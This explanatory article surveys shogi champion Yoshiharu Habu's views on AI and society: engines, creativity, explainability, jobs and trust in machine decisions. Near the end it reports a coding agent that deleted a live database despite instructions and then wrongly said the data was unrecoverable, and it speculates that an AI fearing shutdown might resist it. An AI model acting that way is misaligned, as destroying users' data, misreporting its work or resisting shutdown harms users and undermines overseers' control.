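# Yoshiharu Habu on how society should live alongside artificial intelligence

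## Who is Yoshiharu Habu, and why is he asked about AI and society?

Yoshiharu Habu (born 27 September 1970) is a Japanese professional player of shogi, or Japanese chess, and by most measures the most successful in the game's history. He turned professional in December 1985, aged 15, and won his first major title at 19. In 1996 he became the first player to hold all seven major titles of the time at once, which he did for some months. Players who win a major title often enough earn a lifetime version of it. In December 2017 Habu became the first player to earn all seven lifetime titles, and he is still the only one. The next month he became the first shogi professional to receive the People's Honour Award, which Japan's prime minister gives for achievements in sport, entertainment and other fields. He has won 99 major titles but has held none since December 2018, and in 2022 he dropped out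 of the top class of the ranking league after 29 consecutive terms. He still plays, and in November 2025 he became the first professional to reach 1,600 official wins.

Habu also served as head of the Japan Shogi Association for two years, starting in June 2023. A photograph by Tsunoda (2023), in *Japan Shogi Association chairman Yoshiharu Habu speaks*, shows him addressing the Japan National Press Club in that role in December 2023. He chose not to seek another term, saying he wanted to concentrate on playing. According to a press caption from ImageLink Global, the association elected Ichiyo Shimizu on 6 June 2025, making her the first woman to lead it.

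Since the mid-2010s, broadcasters, business leaders and scientists have also asked Habu about artificial intelligence. They ask him, although he is not a programmer, because software publicly overtook the best shogi players during his career, and the players then had to keep working alongside it.

### Shogi, and how a program judges a position

Shogi, like chess, is a game in which two players each try to trap the other's king. It is played on a board of 81 squares, and a player who captures a piece may later use a turn to put it back on the board as their own. The board therefore doesn't empty out the way a chessboard does, and players have more moves to choose from. A position has about eighty legal moves on average, according to one of Habu's books, cited by the philosopher Ino (2023) in *The Ethics and Philosophy of AI and Robots*. The Government of Japan says shogi has 10^100 times as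 many potential moves as chess.

Nobody can read through all of that. In *Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2018 lecture, the professional Kazuki Kimura explained that years of practice give players a feel for the whole position, so that two or three candidate moves come to mind at once and they think hard about little else. Kimura called this an ability to leave things out. If the first move fails on inspection, the player turns to the second.

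A shogi program, by contrast, plays through an enormous number of continuations and compares the resulting positions using an evaluation function, which gives each position a number showing which side is better and by how much. The program then chooses the move that leads to the best number it can get against good replies. The user sees little of this process. As the developers Shiba and Noda describe it in *The Evolution and Front Line of Shogi AI*, the user enters a position and gets back a recommended move and an evaluation.

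Kimura told his audience that a pawn is worth roughly 150 points on this scale, so a lead of 900 is like being six pawns up, and that 9,999 means checkmate is certain. The programs learned to make these judgements from the records of professionals' games and from playing a great many more, rather than from programmers writing them in by hand. Kimura had heard that, by the time of his lecture, a program could match its predecessors without any human games after two or three days of playing by itself.

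A viewer can tell from a score of 900 who is ahead and by how much, but not why. The scores became popular anyway. The streaming service Niconico put them on screen around 2013, during games between professionals and programs, and people who barely knew the rules could follow a match. Ueyama (2023) reported in *Shogi AI* that the broadcaster NHK now shows them as winning percentages. Much the same software runs free on a cheap laptop. Commentators had a harder time. Kimura remembered how unpleasant it was to explain a position as the expert in the room and then hear that the software's assessment was different. He said that after programs had beaten the best players, nobody minded any more when a commentator got it wrong, and that some viewers had begun to complain that the number spoiled a tense game and wanted to hear what the human thought.

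### "2015"

In 1996 the shogi yearbook asked professionals when a computer would beat one of them. Habu reprinted some of the answers in a 2017 book, from which Ino quotes them. Kunio Yonenaga answered "never". Hifumi Kato and Satoshi Murayama didn't expect it to happen either, and Keiichi Sanada thought the profession was safe for a hundred years. Masataka Goda supposed it would happen eventually, though he didn't believe a machine could surpass human beings. Habu predicted that it would happen in 2015.

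Habu made this forecast before IBM's Deep Blue won its match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so he was not just following the news. Still, it isn't much of a forecast, because he gave only a year and no reasoning. Habu, whose guess was the best, also chose which answers to reprint. How good his guess was depends on what counts as a computer beating a professional.

In 2005 professionals were still giving programs a handicap. That July, Kimura started a game without his bishop and lost, but he thought he would win the next one. He said programs already solved checkmate problems better than any human, but played such laughable moves in the opening and middle game that they rarely got to use that skill. Once they could reach the endgame on level terms, he said, the professional would be in trouble.

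In September 2005 a program called TACOS played a young professional without a handicap and was ahead until the endgame, when he came back to win. Yonenaga, by then head of the Japan Shogi Association, responded by forbidding professionals to play programs in public without permission. According to Kimura, Yonenaga worried that a string of casual exhibition games would sooner or later produce a defeat that damaged the players' standing, and he wanted to save the contest for a big event with a sponsor. He allowed one such event in 2007, in which Akira Watanabe, the Ryuo titleholder, narrowly beat the program Bonanza after it made a mistake near the end.

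The defeats began in October 2010, when a program called Akara 2010 beat Shimizu, then a leading player in the women's game and later Habu's successor at the association. According to *Professional Players versus Computer Shogi*, the researcher Matsubara led the computer's side. In 2012 Yonenaga, who had answered "never", played against a computer himself. He had long since retired from competition, but he practiced against the software for as many hours as an active professional might, looking for weaknesses. He opened with a strange king move, meant to take the program outside its data, but still lost.

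Next, in 2013, five active professionals played five programs, and the programs won three games to one. In the last match of the series, in spring 2017, the program Ponanza defeated Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi. Each side had five hours to think, which the organisers had chosen as the fairest length for a human. Sato had taken the title from Habu the year before, according to the author's note to Sato and Hirose (2026), *Between Great Games and Great Music*. Ponanza had won every game it had played in the series since 2013, and Kimura concluded that it had probably been stronger than professionals like himself for years before they admitted it.

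Habu's predicted date came two years after an active professional first lost a public game to a computer without a handicap, and two years before the reigning Meijin lost to one. The predictions he quoted from colleagues were all much further off.

Nobody has seriously disputed this since, and the programs have kept improving. Morooka (2026) reported in November, in *Shogi AI Has Become Too Strong*, that the side that moves first now wins 80% of games in computer tournaments, even with a handicap. It looks like the first player will eventually be guaranteed a win.

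### From player to commentator on AI

Habu does not appear in Kimura's account of these matches; his role was to talk about shogi AI. In 2015 NHK began planning a documentary with him, and at the first meeting the executive producer asked whether he could beat an AI. Habu replied, in a passage Ino quotes from the 2017 book, that shogi programs were then at about the level of the sprinter Usain Bolt, so with luck he might win. In a few years they would be more like a Formula 1 car, and people would stop thinking of racing them. This forecast is better than the one from 1996 because it also suggests what happens afterwards, since nobody feels that cars have made running pointless. The timing was also right, as Ponanza beat the Meijin about two years later.

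NHK broadcast the programme in May 2016 under the title *Angel or Devil? Yoshiharu Habu Explores Artificial Intelligence*. An hour-long film that seems to be its English version, NHK's *Evolving Artificial Intelligence* (2016), followed on 24 July. The film went beyond shogi to cover the defeat of a leading player of the board game Go, cancer detection, transport, virtual relationships and the possibility of AI running amok. In *The Core of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the book that grew out of the project, Habu compares how players and programs choose their moves and asks what the programs lack.

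More invitations followed within months. In July 2017 Habu joined a discussion at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, with Yuichiro Anzai, a cognitive scientist who headed the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, and Kenichiro Yamanishi, the chairman of Mitsubishi Electric. Keidanren published it that autumn as Anzai, Habu and Yamanishi (2017), *The Relationship between AI and People That Holds the Key to Society 5.0*. In November he provided the commentary for the Japanese edition of *Deep Thinking* (2017), chess champion Garry Kasparov's book about his defeat by a machine. Habu suited the task because he is also one of Japan's strongest chess players and had lost two exhibition games to Kasparov in 2014.

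Habu then published a book-length conversation with the biologist Shinya Yamanaka, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. *The Future of Humans, the Future of AI* (Yamanaka and Habu, 2018) has chapters on stem cells and medicine, one on why shogi players lost to AI, and another on whether AI will one day rule over people. The catalogue summary describes the two men as predicting what the world will be like in ten and a hundred years.

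In January 2022, Habu spoke with Sota Fujii, then a young champion, about the value of meeting face to face (Habu and Fujii, *The Game as Communication*). In April 2026, he wrote the opening essay for a magazine issue, on how players can rely on AI and still think for themselves (Habu, 2026, *AI and the Unknown*). He wrote that nearly every professional now uses AI in some way.

### Why a shogi player?

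Habu was asked about AI and society partly because many people in Japan were uneasy about AI, and shogi players had already faced it. In 2016 the government had adopted the name Society 5.0 for a future society built on data, AI and robots. It needed the public to find this future attractive, but many found it worrying. People were talking about the singularity, the supposed moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil put at 2045. In shogi, that moment seemed to have already come. The government used Ponanza's victory over the Meijin as its example of the singularity drawing closer, and a member of Kimura's audience told him that it had already happened in shogi, then asked what players did to get along with AI. When Keidanren introduced its 2017 conversation, it mentioned public unease about rapid change and presented Habu as the leading figure in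 a game that had faced AI.

In 2018, shogi was one of the few professions whose members could describe from experience what it is like when a machine corrects the experts. Kimura said that professional strategy had changed a good deal within about a year of the Meijin's defeat. For decades, players had built a solid defence around the king before attacking. The programs showed that attacking first often worked better, and that moves players had always rejected by trained intuition were good.

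Other players can discuss this too. The journalist Okawa, who wrote *Testimony: The Habu Generation* (2020), had earlier published long interviews with eleven professionals, including Habu, about shogi software. Habu stands out for his fame, the answer he gave in 1996, and his willingness to talk about hospitals and companies as well as shogi openings.

Shogi may not be a good guide to hospitals and companies. It has fixed rules and no element of chance, both players see everything, and one of them wins at the end. Kimura once asked a programmer why AI developers had taken up the game. The programmer answered that a change to a program can do hidden damage, and that wins and losses let developers measure whether the program has really improved. Most work has no such score, so anyone arguing from shogi has to show that the argument also applies there. Habu does this better for some of his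 arguments than for others.

Habu is a well-informed observer. He doesn't build AI systems, and he has never been responsible for public policy on them. Apart from the 2017 book and the 2026 essay, most of what he has published on the subject is conversation in Japanese that an editor turned into print. Conversation suits quick comparisons like the one with Bolt, and speakers seldom have to define their terms or answer a determined objection. He shared the Keidanren discussion with a cognitive scientist and an industrialist, and the 2018 book with a Nobel laureate, and some of the most striking remarks are theirs.

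## What work does he expect AI to take over, and what does he think stays with people?

Habu distinguished machine work from human work most clearly in his closing remarks at Keidanren, which Anzai and colleagues published in 2017. He said AI is best at "optimisation", so he thought it would be natural for society to come to rely on it for infrastructure, energy and food. He saw communication between people differently. His example was the training of people, some part of which he expected to stay the same however far the technology advanced.

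Optimising means searching a large number of possible arrangements for the one that does best on some measure. A shogi program does this with moves, using its evaluation function. Running an electricity grid is fairly similar, because there are far too many ways of running the power stations for anyone to compare, and an operator can count costs and blackouts. Food is less like shogi, because somebody first has to decide how much extra to pay for safety. The cheapest way to feed a country may also be the way that fails worst after a bad harvest. Habu didn't say who should choose the measure. Yamanishi, the Mitsubishi Electric chairman, came closer when he called AI a tool and said that human will decides the goals, a point Habu's argument needs.

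This forecast is hard to judge because Habu didn't say when the change would come or how large it would be. The picture of AI behind it is dated, since most people now know AI as something that talks and writes, which brings it into communication, the area he reserved for people. But he claimed only that some part of communication would stay the same, without saying which, so nothing AI does could prove him wrong.

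Habu also thought machines might take over some skilled manual work. He said a moving machine has to act too quickly to wait for an answer from a distant data centre. He saw a future here for methods that reach a good decision in a few steps, and he connected them with the question of whether machines could do what craftsmen and skilled factory workers do. He suggested that Japan might make life more convenient and train people at the same time, but he didn't explain how the training would work. In a factory case Yamanishi had described, new tools instead reduced the skill workers needed. Workers had varied a lot in how well they tightened screws, so his company gave them connected tools that tell them exactly what to do and judge the result, and quality rose sharply.

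Habu expected AI and people to share the work of education. He hoped that where a million or ten million people are learning the same basics, past data could show which teaching methods work best, and that the methods would keep improving. He also hoped that as data about each person builds up from birth, teachers could fit the method to the individual. Both hopes involve optimisation and depend on a good measure of learning. Exam marks would work for arithmetic but less well for judgement. The second hope would also require people to hand over a record of their lives from birth, and Anzai, not Habu, discussed how to earn the public's trust with personal data. By April 2026 Habu expected AI to do slightly more. He wrote in *AI and the Unknown* that some people who bring their own questions to AI will be able to improve without a teacher.

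### Why a program might throw away a good idea

Habu's main argument that some work will stay with people is about creativity, and he draws it from shogi. He granted that AI has a creativity of its own, since a program can pick moves partly at random to avoid repeating itself. But he said random choice alone doesn't produce the kind of breakthrough people come up with, because a creative idea looks bad at first. The evaluation function scores it at minus 300 or minus 500, and the program stops considering it. In real games, though, a line very often stays negative for ten or twenty moves before turning positive. He concluded that AI can't have this kind of creativity.

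In an invented example, a player can choose between a quiet move and an odd one. The odd move scores minus 300, which means it seems to lose two pawns.

| Moves ahead | Score after the quiet move | Score after the odd move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50 | −300 |
| 6 | +60 | −500 |
| 12 | +60 | −200 |
| 18 | +70 | +400 |

A program that reads six moves ahead scores the quiet move at +60 and the odd one at −500, so it plays the quiet move. An otherwise identical program that reads eighteen moves ahead scores them at +70 and +400, so it plays the odd one. But if the opponent has a reply at move ten that avoids the trouble, the +400 disappears, and the first program was right to reject the odd move.

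Searching that far ahead takes a lot of computation. With about eighty legal moves in each position, there are something like 10^38 possible sequences of twenty moves. Programs therefore follow promising lines a long way and search bad-looking ones less deeply. Habu told the others that shogi programs had borrowed their search from Stockfish, a chess program. His complaint is partly fair, because a score of minus 300 can stop a program from searching as far as move eighteen. But this is a limit of time and hardware, and with more of both the program also searches further down the bad-looking lines.

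Training can also get round the problem without extra reading. If positions like the one after the odd move keep leading to wins in the games a program learns from, training raises their score, and the next version may rate the odd move at plus 200 straight away.

Habu gave good evidence against his own argument in the same conversation. He said that programs can play each other at a rate of one game a second, and that nearly all of it looks meaningless to a human. Yet ten thousand or a hundred thousand such games contain some brilliant ideas. He thought a human wouldn't find some of these moves in a hundred years. Others turn out to be openings that were common fifty or a hundred years ago. Professionals had dropped them because they looked bad, and the software found that they weren't so bad after all. This reverses the roles in his argument, because the software recovered ideas that people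 had rejected.

He had some reason for caution. In Business Insider Japan's *Shogi Master Yoshiharu Habu Reveals How Deep Learning Is Transforming the Game* (2020), he said that following the software's suggestions for more than a dozen moves had ended badly quite a few times. This is the reverse case of the same blind spot, in which a line looks good at first but turns bad later. The programs of those years probably misjudged positions about that far ahead, but he was wrong to treat their weakness as a limit on AI in general.

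Mathematics is a harder test than shogi, because a half-finished proof has no running score and an approach can look hopeless until the last step. AI has passed that test too. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems that the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). Habu's claim that AI can't stay with an idea until it succeeds has turned out to be wrong.

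A weaker version of the argument might hold for things that nobody can play out in advance, such as a novel or a new business. But people judge those ideas too, and publishers and investors turn down most of what looks bad to them. Habu would have to show that people are better than machines at sticking with ideas that look bad but turn out to be good, and he didn't try to. He also didn't extend the argument to jobs. Yamanishi was the one who said that creative work such as design and engineering would still need people.

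### Nobel Prizes, Bach and a pear

Anzai had told the group about a symposium where someone asked the Nobel laureate Susumu Tonegawa whether AI could win the prize. Tonegawa answered that it could, once it wanted to. Anzai took this to mean that ambition would remain a human strength. Habu took a more mechanical view, saying that AI might produce Nobel-class work if it studied enough Nobel-winning research.

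That was a good guess for 2017. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Habu was closer about the result than about how AI would achieve it, since AlphaFold learned from known protein structures rather than from prizewinning papers. Two of the 2025 laureates, Shimon Sakaguchi and Susumu Kitagawa, agreed at a forum in Kyoto that science still needs humans, as Kyodo News reported in *2 Japanese Nobel laureates agree humans still needed despite AI evolution* (2025). Their view is consistent with Habu's guess, since he had said only that AI might produce the work.

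He was much surer about what AI would never make. His example was Funassyi, a shrieking, leaping pear who is the unofficial mascot of the city of Funabashi. Funassyi is one of Japan's many deliberately slapdash mascots, known as *yuru-kyara*. Habu said AI could compose like Bach or paint like Rembrandt, but it could absolutely never create something when nobody can tell whether it means anything. He added that such things matter more in society than one might think, and that only people would make them. Anzai, a scientist, also doubted that AI could design products that win people's hearts, but he kept repeating that nobody could rule it out, and his caution has held up better than Habu's certainty.

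Habu had said that AI couldn't make a character like Funassyi at all, but it can. In early 2025, many AI-generated characters with mock-Italian names spread through social media, including a shark in trainers called Tralalero Tralala and a ballerina with a coffee cup for a head. Children loved them, and it would be hard to say what they meant. One can still argue that the sense of humour was human, because people wrote the prompts and shared the results they found funny. Funassyi, too, owes a lot to the person jumping about inside the suit.

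In his 2018 book with Yamanaka, Habu seems to move the limit of what AI can create from mascots to novels. A student essay on the Chinese translation, *The "Black Box" of Thinking*, reports the two men's conclusion second-hand, as a slogan: AI can compose Bach's music but can't write a Haruki Murakami novel. The essay also describes a listening test from the book in which an audience heard real Bach, an AI imitation and a human imitation, and most people thought the human imitation was the most mechanical. So Habu and Yamanaka already knew that listeners could mistake machine work for human work.

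The student then quotes Habu as saying that works have meaning because individual human bodies produce them. This is a different kind of claim from the one about Funassyi. Even if an AI wrote a novel that every reader took for Murakami's, Habu could still say it meant less because nobody had lived it. No experiment on the text can settle that, but one can ask whether audiences care. Deezer, a streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that these make up only 1–3% of what people play. This supports Habu only weakly, because Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

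### The apprentice at the side of the board

In shogi, one task passing from people to machines is writing down every move of an official game, which was mostly a job for apprentices who hoped to become professionals. Business Insider Japan reported more than 3,000 official games a year and a chronic shortage of scorekeepers, partly because more apprentices were staying on at school and university. Habu said livestreams had also contributed. Sitting beside the professionals used to be the best way for apprentices to study, he said, but now they could watch several games at once from home.

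The electronics company Ricoh and the Japan Shogi Association developed a replacement, which they presented in June 2019. A camera on the ceiling films the board, and software trained on about 20,000 pictures of pieces works out where each one is. This is difficult because the lettering differs from set to set, the grain of the wood interferes with recognition, and players' hands get in the way. The software therefore checks its results against the rules of shogi. If it detects an illegal move, it has probably misread a piece, and it corrects the error. Habu tried the system during the interview and was impressed by its speed and accuracy.

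Ricoh hosts this article on its website, and two of the people quoted in it built the system, so it isn't an independent test. It describes trials in a women's tournament that Ricoh sponsors and a plan for full use from April 2020, but gives no error rates. Its account of why the association wanted the system is believable enough.

The case falls on both sides of Habu's division. The apprentice was doing a routine job, which a machine can do, while also learning from the best players in the country, which is part of training people. Automating the job did little harm in shogi, because livestreams had already given apprentices another way to learn and there was nobody to lay off. Other professions may not have a substitute ready when machines take over junior work.

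### What he leaves out about jobs

Habu offered no forecast of unemployment, and no policy for dealing with it, at Keidanren, in the 2020 interview or in the 2026 essay. The catalogue entry for the book with Yamanaka lists the question of how Japan can become a country rich in talent, but nothing about unemployment. Tsunoda recorded that Habu spoke at the Japan National Press Club in December 2023, but not what he said. According to the Foreign Press Center Japan's *AI and Humans* (2017), the University of Tokyo professor Kuniyoshi Sakai called the fear of AI stealing jobs an "unwarranted concern" in an April 2017 dialogue with Habu. At Keidanren, Habu's only concern about working hours was for robots. He wondered whether it would be right to make them work day and night all year if AI ever acquired feelings and ambitions.

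Habu came closest to the subject when he compared AI to automatic ticket gates at railway stations. Station staff used to punch tickets by hand. People resisted the gates a little when they arrived, but now don't even notice them, and he expected people to get used to AI in the same way. His comparison was about passengers, but a writer in the labour magazine *Business Labor Trend* (2017) used the same example to ask what happened to the staff. Many could no longer do their old work, but most didn't become unemployed, because stations had other jobs to fill and new shops in the station buildings created more. The writer warned that the next changes would come faster, and then discussed self-driving cars. Habu had picked out self-driving cars at Keidanren as the likely symbol of Society 5.0, but he didn't mention drivers' jobs. Yamanishi mentioned them only to say that the technology would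 help with a shortage of drivers.

Others in Japan have made the forecast that Habu avoids. The economist Tomohiro Inoue predicted in a 2016 book that AI able to handle most kinds of task would appear around 2030. In *Work in the Future Society of 2050*, a more recent set of slides, he expects explosive growth together with serious unemployment. People who lose their wages buy less, so demand may not keep up with what the machines can produce, and prices and output could slump. Inoue proposes a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Habu's advice in 2026 was for individuals. He said that using AI only to save effort is a waste, and that people should use it to develop their own talent.

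The evidence so far doesn't show the mass unemployment that Inoue fears, but there are signs of trouble for people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, though total staff numbers showed no clear fall. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Habu made no predictions about employment for these studies to refute, but they bear on his hope that humans will keep training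 people, because much of that training happens in a first job.

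## How far does he trust machines to decide, and what worries him?

Habu expected society to rely on AI for energy and food, but he doubted that it should depend on AI completely. He said at Keidanren that shogi software had improved so fast because a computer can settle everything in shogi by itself. He added that AI was now moving into the real world, which is more complicated and full of constraints.

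### Answers without reasons

In the conversation that Anzai and colleagues published, Habu's first complaint was about deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. A network of simple calculating units works through examples and adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers are good. An engineer can print out all of those numbers and still not find the reason for an answer. Habu called this a black box because the results are impressive but nobody can see how the system reached them. He said that when a new technology spreads, somebody has to explain to new users how it works, so AI would need a mechanism or a person able to explain it properly.

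A shogi program's score combines about 10,000 factors, according to Business Insider Japan, but a player who doubts the score can test it by playing the position out. People who are refused a loan by a bank's software can't test the decision, and without a reason they don't know whether to appeal. Yamanishi made a similar point about companies, where managers have to account for their decisions. He doubted that AI could do that for them.

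Habu didn't say who should provide the explanation or how good it has to be. Most people don't mind using lifts and telephones without understanding them, because they can see whether the devices work and because the manufacturers employ people who understand them. Habu's phrase "a mechanism or a person" seems to allow for this. With deep learning, though, even the manufacturer's experts can't fully explain the system.

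People are partly black boxes too. Habu said that players on their own couldn't see how they were choosing their moves, and that comparing themselves with software had made their strengths and weaknesses much clearer. In a passage of the 2017 book that Ino quotes, he describes players immediately rejecting about 90% of the possible moves by intuition. If a player later gives a reason for ignoring one of those moves, it may be little more than a guess. This complicates Anzai's view that humans can explain themselves because they think in language, whereas a shogi program can't explain its moves.

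Anzai's contrast no longer holds for machines, since chatbots will give a reason for almost anything, though it may not be the true one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. They also reported that their technique gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can see into part of the black box, but Habu's worry still stands. A fluent but wrong explanation may even be worse than none, because people who accept it stop asking.

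His demand was not new in 2017. *Towards AI Research and Development Guidelines* (Hori, 2016), a set of slides for a Japanese government panel, listed eight draft principles for AI developers, including transparency and accountability. Hori, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, also asked who was supposed to follow them and whether they meant much while giant American companies were so far ahead. Habu's call for someone to explain AI faces the same difficulty.

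### The drone

Habu thought a major difference between people and AI was that AI couldn't learn and infer at the same time. He gave the example of drones, which a person who has never seen one can learn to recognise after seeing only a few. An AI system trained on pictures of drones can recognise them too, but a system without drones in its data can't identify one. Habu questioned depending completely on AI because, he said, society is full of things that no data set covers.

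This was a fair description of image recognition at the time. Developers trained a system on thousands of labelled pictures, then stopped training it and put it to use. To make it recognise drones as well, they had to collect pictures of them and train it again.

The example went out of date within three years. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a large language model could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request. In one test, they made up the word "Gigamuru", told the model it was a Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence using it. The model wrote about getting one from an uncle and loving to play it at home. Later models can do much the same with pictures. A user can show the model an unfamiliar object, name it, and ask whether it appears in the next photograph.

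Habu was still right about part of the mechanism, because the numbers inside the network usually don't change during such a conversation. The new word is only in the text the model is working from, and unless the system saves it, the next conversation starts without it.

The practical danger also remained after the example was out of date. In May 2023, the town of Eiheiji in Fukui prefecture began Japan's first service with vehicles allowed to drive themselves with no driver in charge. The electric carts ran along an old railway line at up to 12 kilometres an hour. That October, one of them bumped into a bicycle left beside the path, a common object on a very simple route. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped until the following March. The explanation was that the cart's image recognition hadn't been trained on enough pictures of bicycles without riders.

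Even so, "don't depend on it completely" is weak advice, because hardly anyone proposes complete dependence. It is harder to decide what should happen when the system encounters something unfamiliar, and people don't always cope well with that either. Habu's April 2026 essay, *AI and the Unknown*, describes professional players who prepared with AI and made mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

### One move at a time

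Habu's other technical complaint was that shogi software basically doesn't think in sequence, but picks whatever move seems right in the current position. To a human, its play therefore seems to have no consistency, direction or strategy. He expected people to go on finding this strange.

A program looks ahead, but it searches again after each of the opponent's replies, without favouring the plan it was following. Suppose a player has spent ten moves preparing an attack on the left, and the opponent then leaves a weakness on the right. A program will switch sides if it calculates that this is better, while a human may carry on with the attack because of the work already put into it. In shogi, the program's ability to drop a plan is mostly a strength.

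Consistency matters more where other people have to plan around a decision. A tax office that treated two identical cases differently would be unfair even if each ruling looked reasonable by itself, and a hospital can't easily organise its staff around a treatment plan that changes every hour. Habu talked only about how strange the software's play feels, but the need for consistency would have been a better reason for his concern.

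He had softened the point by 2020, when he told Business Insider Japan that shogi software had become increasingly humanlike. Language models have also weakened his point. Lindsey and colleagues found that when their model wrote a rhyming couplet, it had often chosen the last word of the second line before starting that line. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a different line leading to a different rhyme. The model was planning on a very small scale rather than choosing each word afresh.

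### Who makes the last decision?

Yamanishi, rather than Habu, proposed a rule for when a machine should stop deciding. He raised the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. He said engineers were arguing about the programmer's ethics and the test data, but no two accidents are alike, so self-driving technology would never arrive if they argued over each one. He suggested that when a choice becomes ethical, the AI should stop deciding and leave it to the tram's crew.

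A person may not be able to take control in time. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers nearly 17 metres every second, and a passenger who has been reading needs several seconds to understand what is going on. In a driverless bus there may be nobody to take over. Yamanishi hoped that such vehicles would keep public transport alive in areas that are losing population. He also suggested the reverse, that a car might take control from a driver who got into difficulty.

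His company's lifts offer a better model. After a moderate earthquake, he said, a lift can check itself and restart if it finds nothing wrong, but after a major one a person has to inspect it first. Handing a decision to a person makes sense when the machine can wait safely, as a stopped lift can but a car about to hit someone can't.

A late handover can also leave the human with the blame. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who hadn't been watching the road, but not the company. A year earlier, in a magazine conversation with Habu, Kuniyoshi Sakai had used an accident involving automated driving to warn that people who rely on AI may shift responsibility onto it, according to a summary by the Foreign Press Center Japan. He added that people could lose the ability to make proper decisions if they relied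 on AI too much for the sake of efficiency, and that this would lead to the decline of civilisation.

The summary gives only Sakai's views, not Habu's. Sakai (2025) kept to this line in *Learning That Changes the Brain*, a set of lecture slides, calling present-day AI a threat to the brain and wanting it regulated. Habu wrote in the 2026 essay that he did not mean to say AI weakens people's thinking.

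Habu came closest to stating his own rule in the 2020 interview, where he said that the software's scores are probabilities, not absolute truths, and that players still have to decide what to do. That rule is enough in shogi, because a player who trusts a bad score is the one who loses. A doctor, however, doesn't suffer the consequences of trusting a bad score, and may not have been free to ignore it. Habu didn't discuss cases like that, and when the moderator asked him after the trolley proposal what AI couldn't do, he talked about creativity.

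### Ticket gates and self-driving cars

Despite these doubts, Habu didn't expect people to have much trouble accepting AI. When the moderator asked what process society would have to go through, he pointed to ticket gates, which passengers no longer notice. He added that if self-driving cars were introduced smoothly, people would understand AI differently and accept other uses more easily.

Yamanishi told the group that the government wanted driverless transport services from around 2020, but Japan didn't change its traffic law to allow them until April 2023. By then, ChatGPT had been out for several months. Most people met modern AI through a chatbot rather than a car, so self-driving cars didn't prepare the public for other kinds of AI the way Habu had imagined they would.

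Experience abroad suggests he was partly right that people would get used to driverless cars. Waymo's driverless taxis became an ordinary sight in San Francisco. But a car that fails can do more harm than a ticket gate that fails, and acceptance can be lost. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. A few months later, a crowd in San Francisco set fire to a Waymo.

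Ticket gates are also a poor comparison for a more basic reason. A gate either opens or stays shut, and everyone can see which it has done. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, can go wrong in far more ways. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent and had told it not to change anything. It deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be recovered. Programmers have kept using such agents, as Habu would have predicted. But his comparison only supports the prediction that people will get used to a technology. It doesn't show that they are wise to, since people can get used to something dangerous.

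Getting used to AI may also undo Habu's earlier demand for explanations, because people who no longer notice a system don't ask anyone to explain it. He partly recognized this, saying that AI already selects much of the information people see, that it would greatly affect their tastes and sensibilities, and that it might be doing so without their knowing. Yet he regarded this as natural, because humans are good at adapting.

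In Habu's story about the gates, only the passengers change. In his slides, Hori described an alternative from the philosophy of technology, in which technology and society shape each other. He wanted engineers to be able to alter even the inner workings of their systems in response to social concerns. Anzai gave a reason this matters more for AI than for earlier machines. Even the people who build a shogi program don't foresee its moves, he said, so ethics and law become important.

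### Fear, feelings and the singularity

As Ino quotes him, Habu says in the 2017 book that players narrow down their moves by an "aesthetic sense", a feeling for which moves look right, and that AI doesn't seem to have one. Habu thinks this is because AI has no fear. Humans survived by ruling out dangerous options without thinking about them, and the moves that look beautiful to a player tend to be close to familiar, basic shapes. A program doesn't rule out moves this way, so it plays some that humans never consider.

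A machine's lack of anxiety helps it in shogi, where the worst that can happen is a lost game. Anzai said at Keidanren that it might not help elsewhere, because anxiety acts as a control by making even a deeply focused professional step back. A robot with the goal of working would keep going.

But a machine doesn't need to feel anything to be careful. Engineers can make a car slow down whenever its cameras give conflicting readings, and they can give a small chance of disaster heavy weight in the measure a system optimises. The danger is that they leave something out. Fear has an advantage here because it can stop a person who can't say what is wrong.

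Habu also wrote that the real terror might come when AI does begin to feel fear, because humans would no longer be able to understand it. The passage doesn't say what such an AI would do, but he may have meant that a machine afraid of being switched off might try to prevent it. Ino thinks AI has no prospect of autonomy in Kant's sense, a will that gives itself its own law, and he calls the worry that runaway AI could threaten civilisation groundless. He argues that designers or operators are responsible for whatever AI does wrong. He may be right about responsibility, but his reassurance doesn't follow, because Replit's agent deleted the database without that kind of autonomy.

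At Keidanren, Habu raised the issue of how people should treat machines with feelings when he asked about making robots work day and night. He called such machines almost science fiction, but said researchers had to think about the possibility if the chance wasn't zero. A robot that never tired might not mind the hours, so it may matter more whether it could suffer and whether it could refuse.

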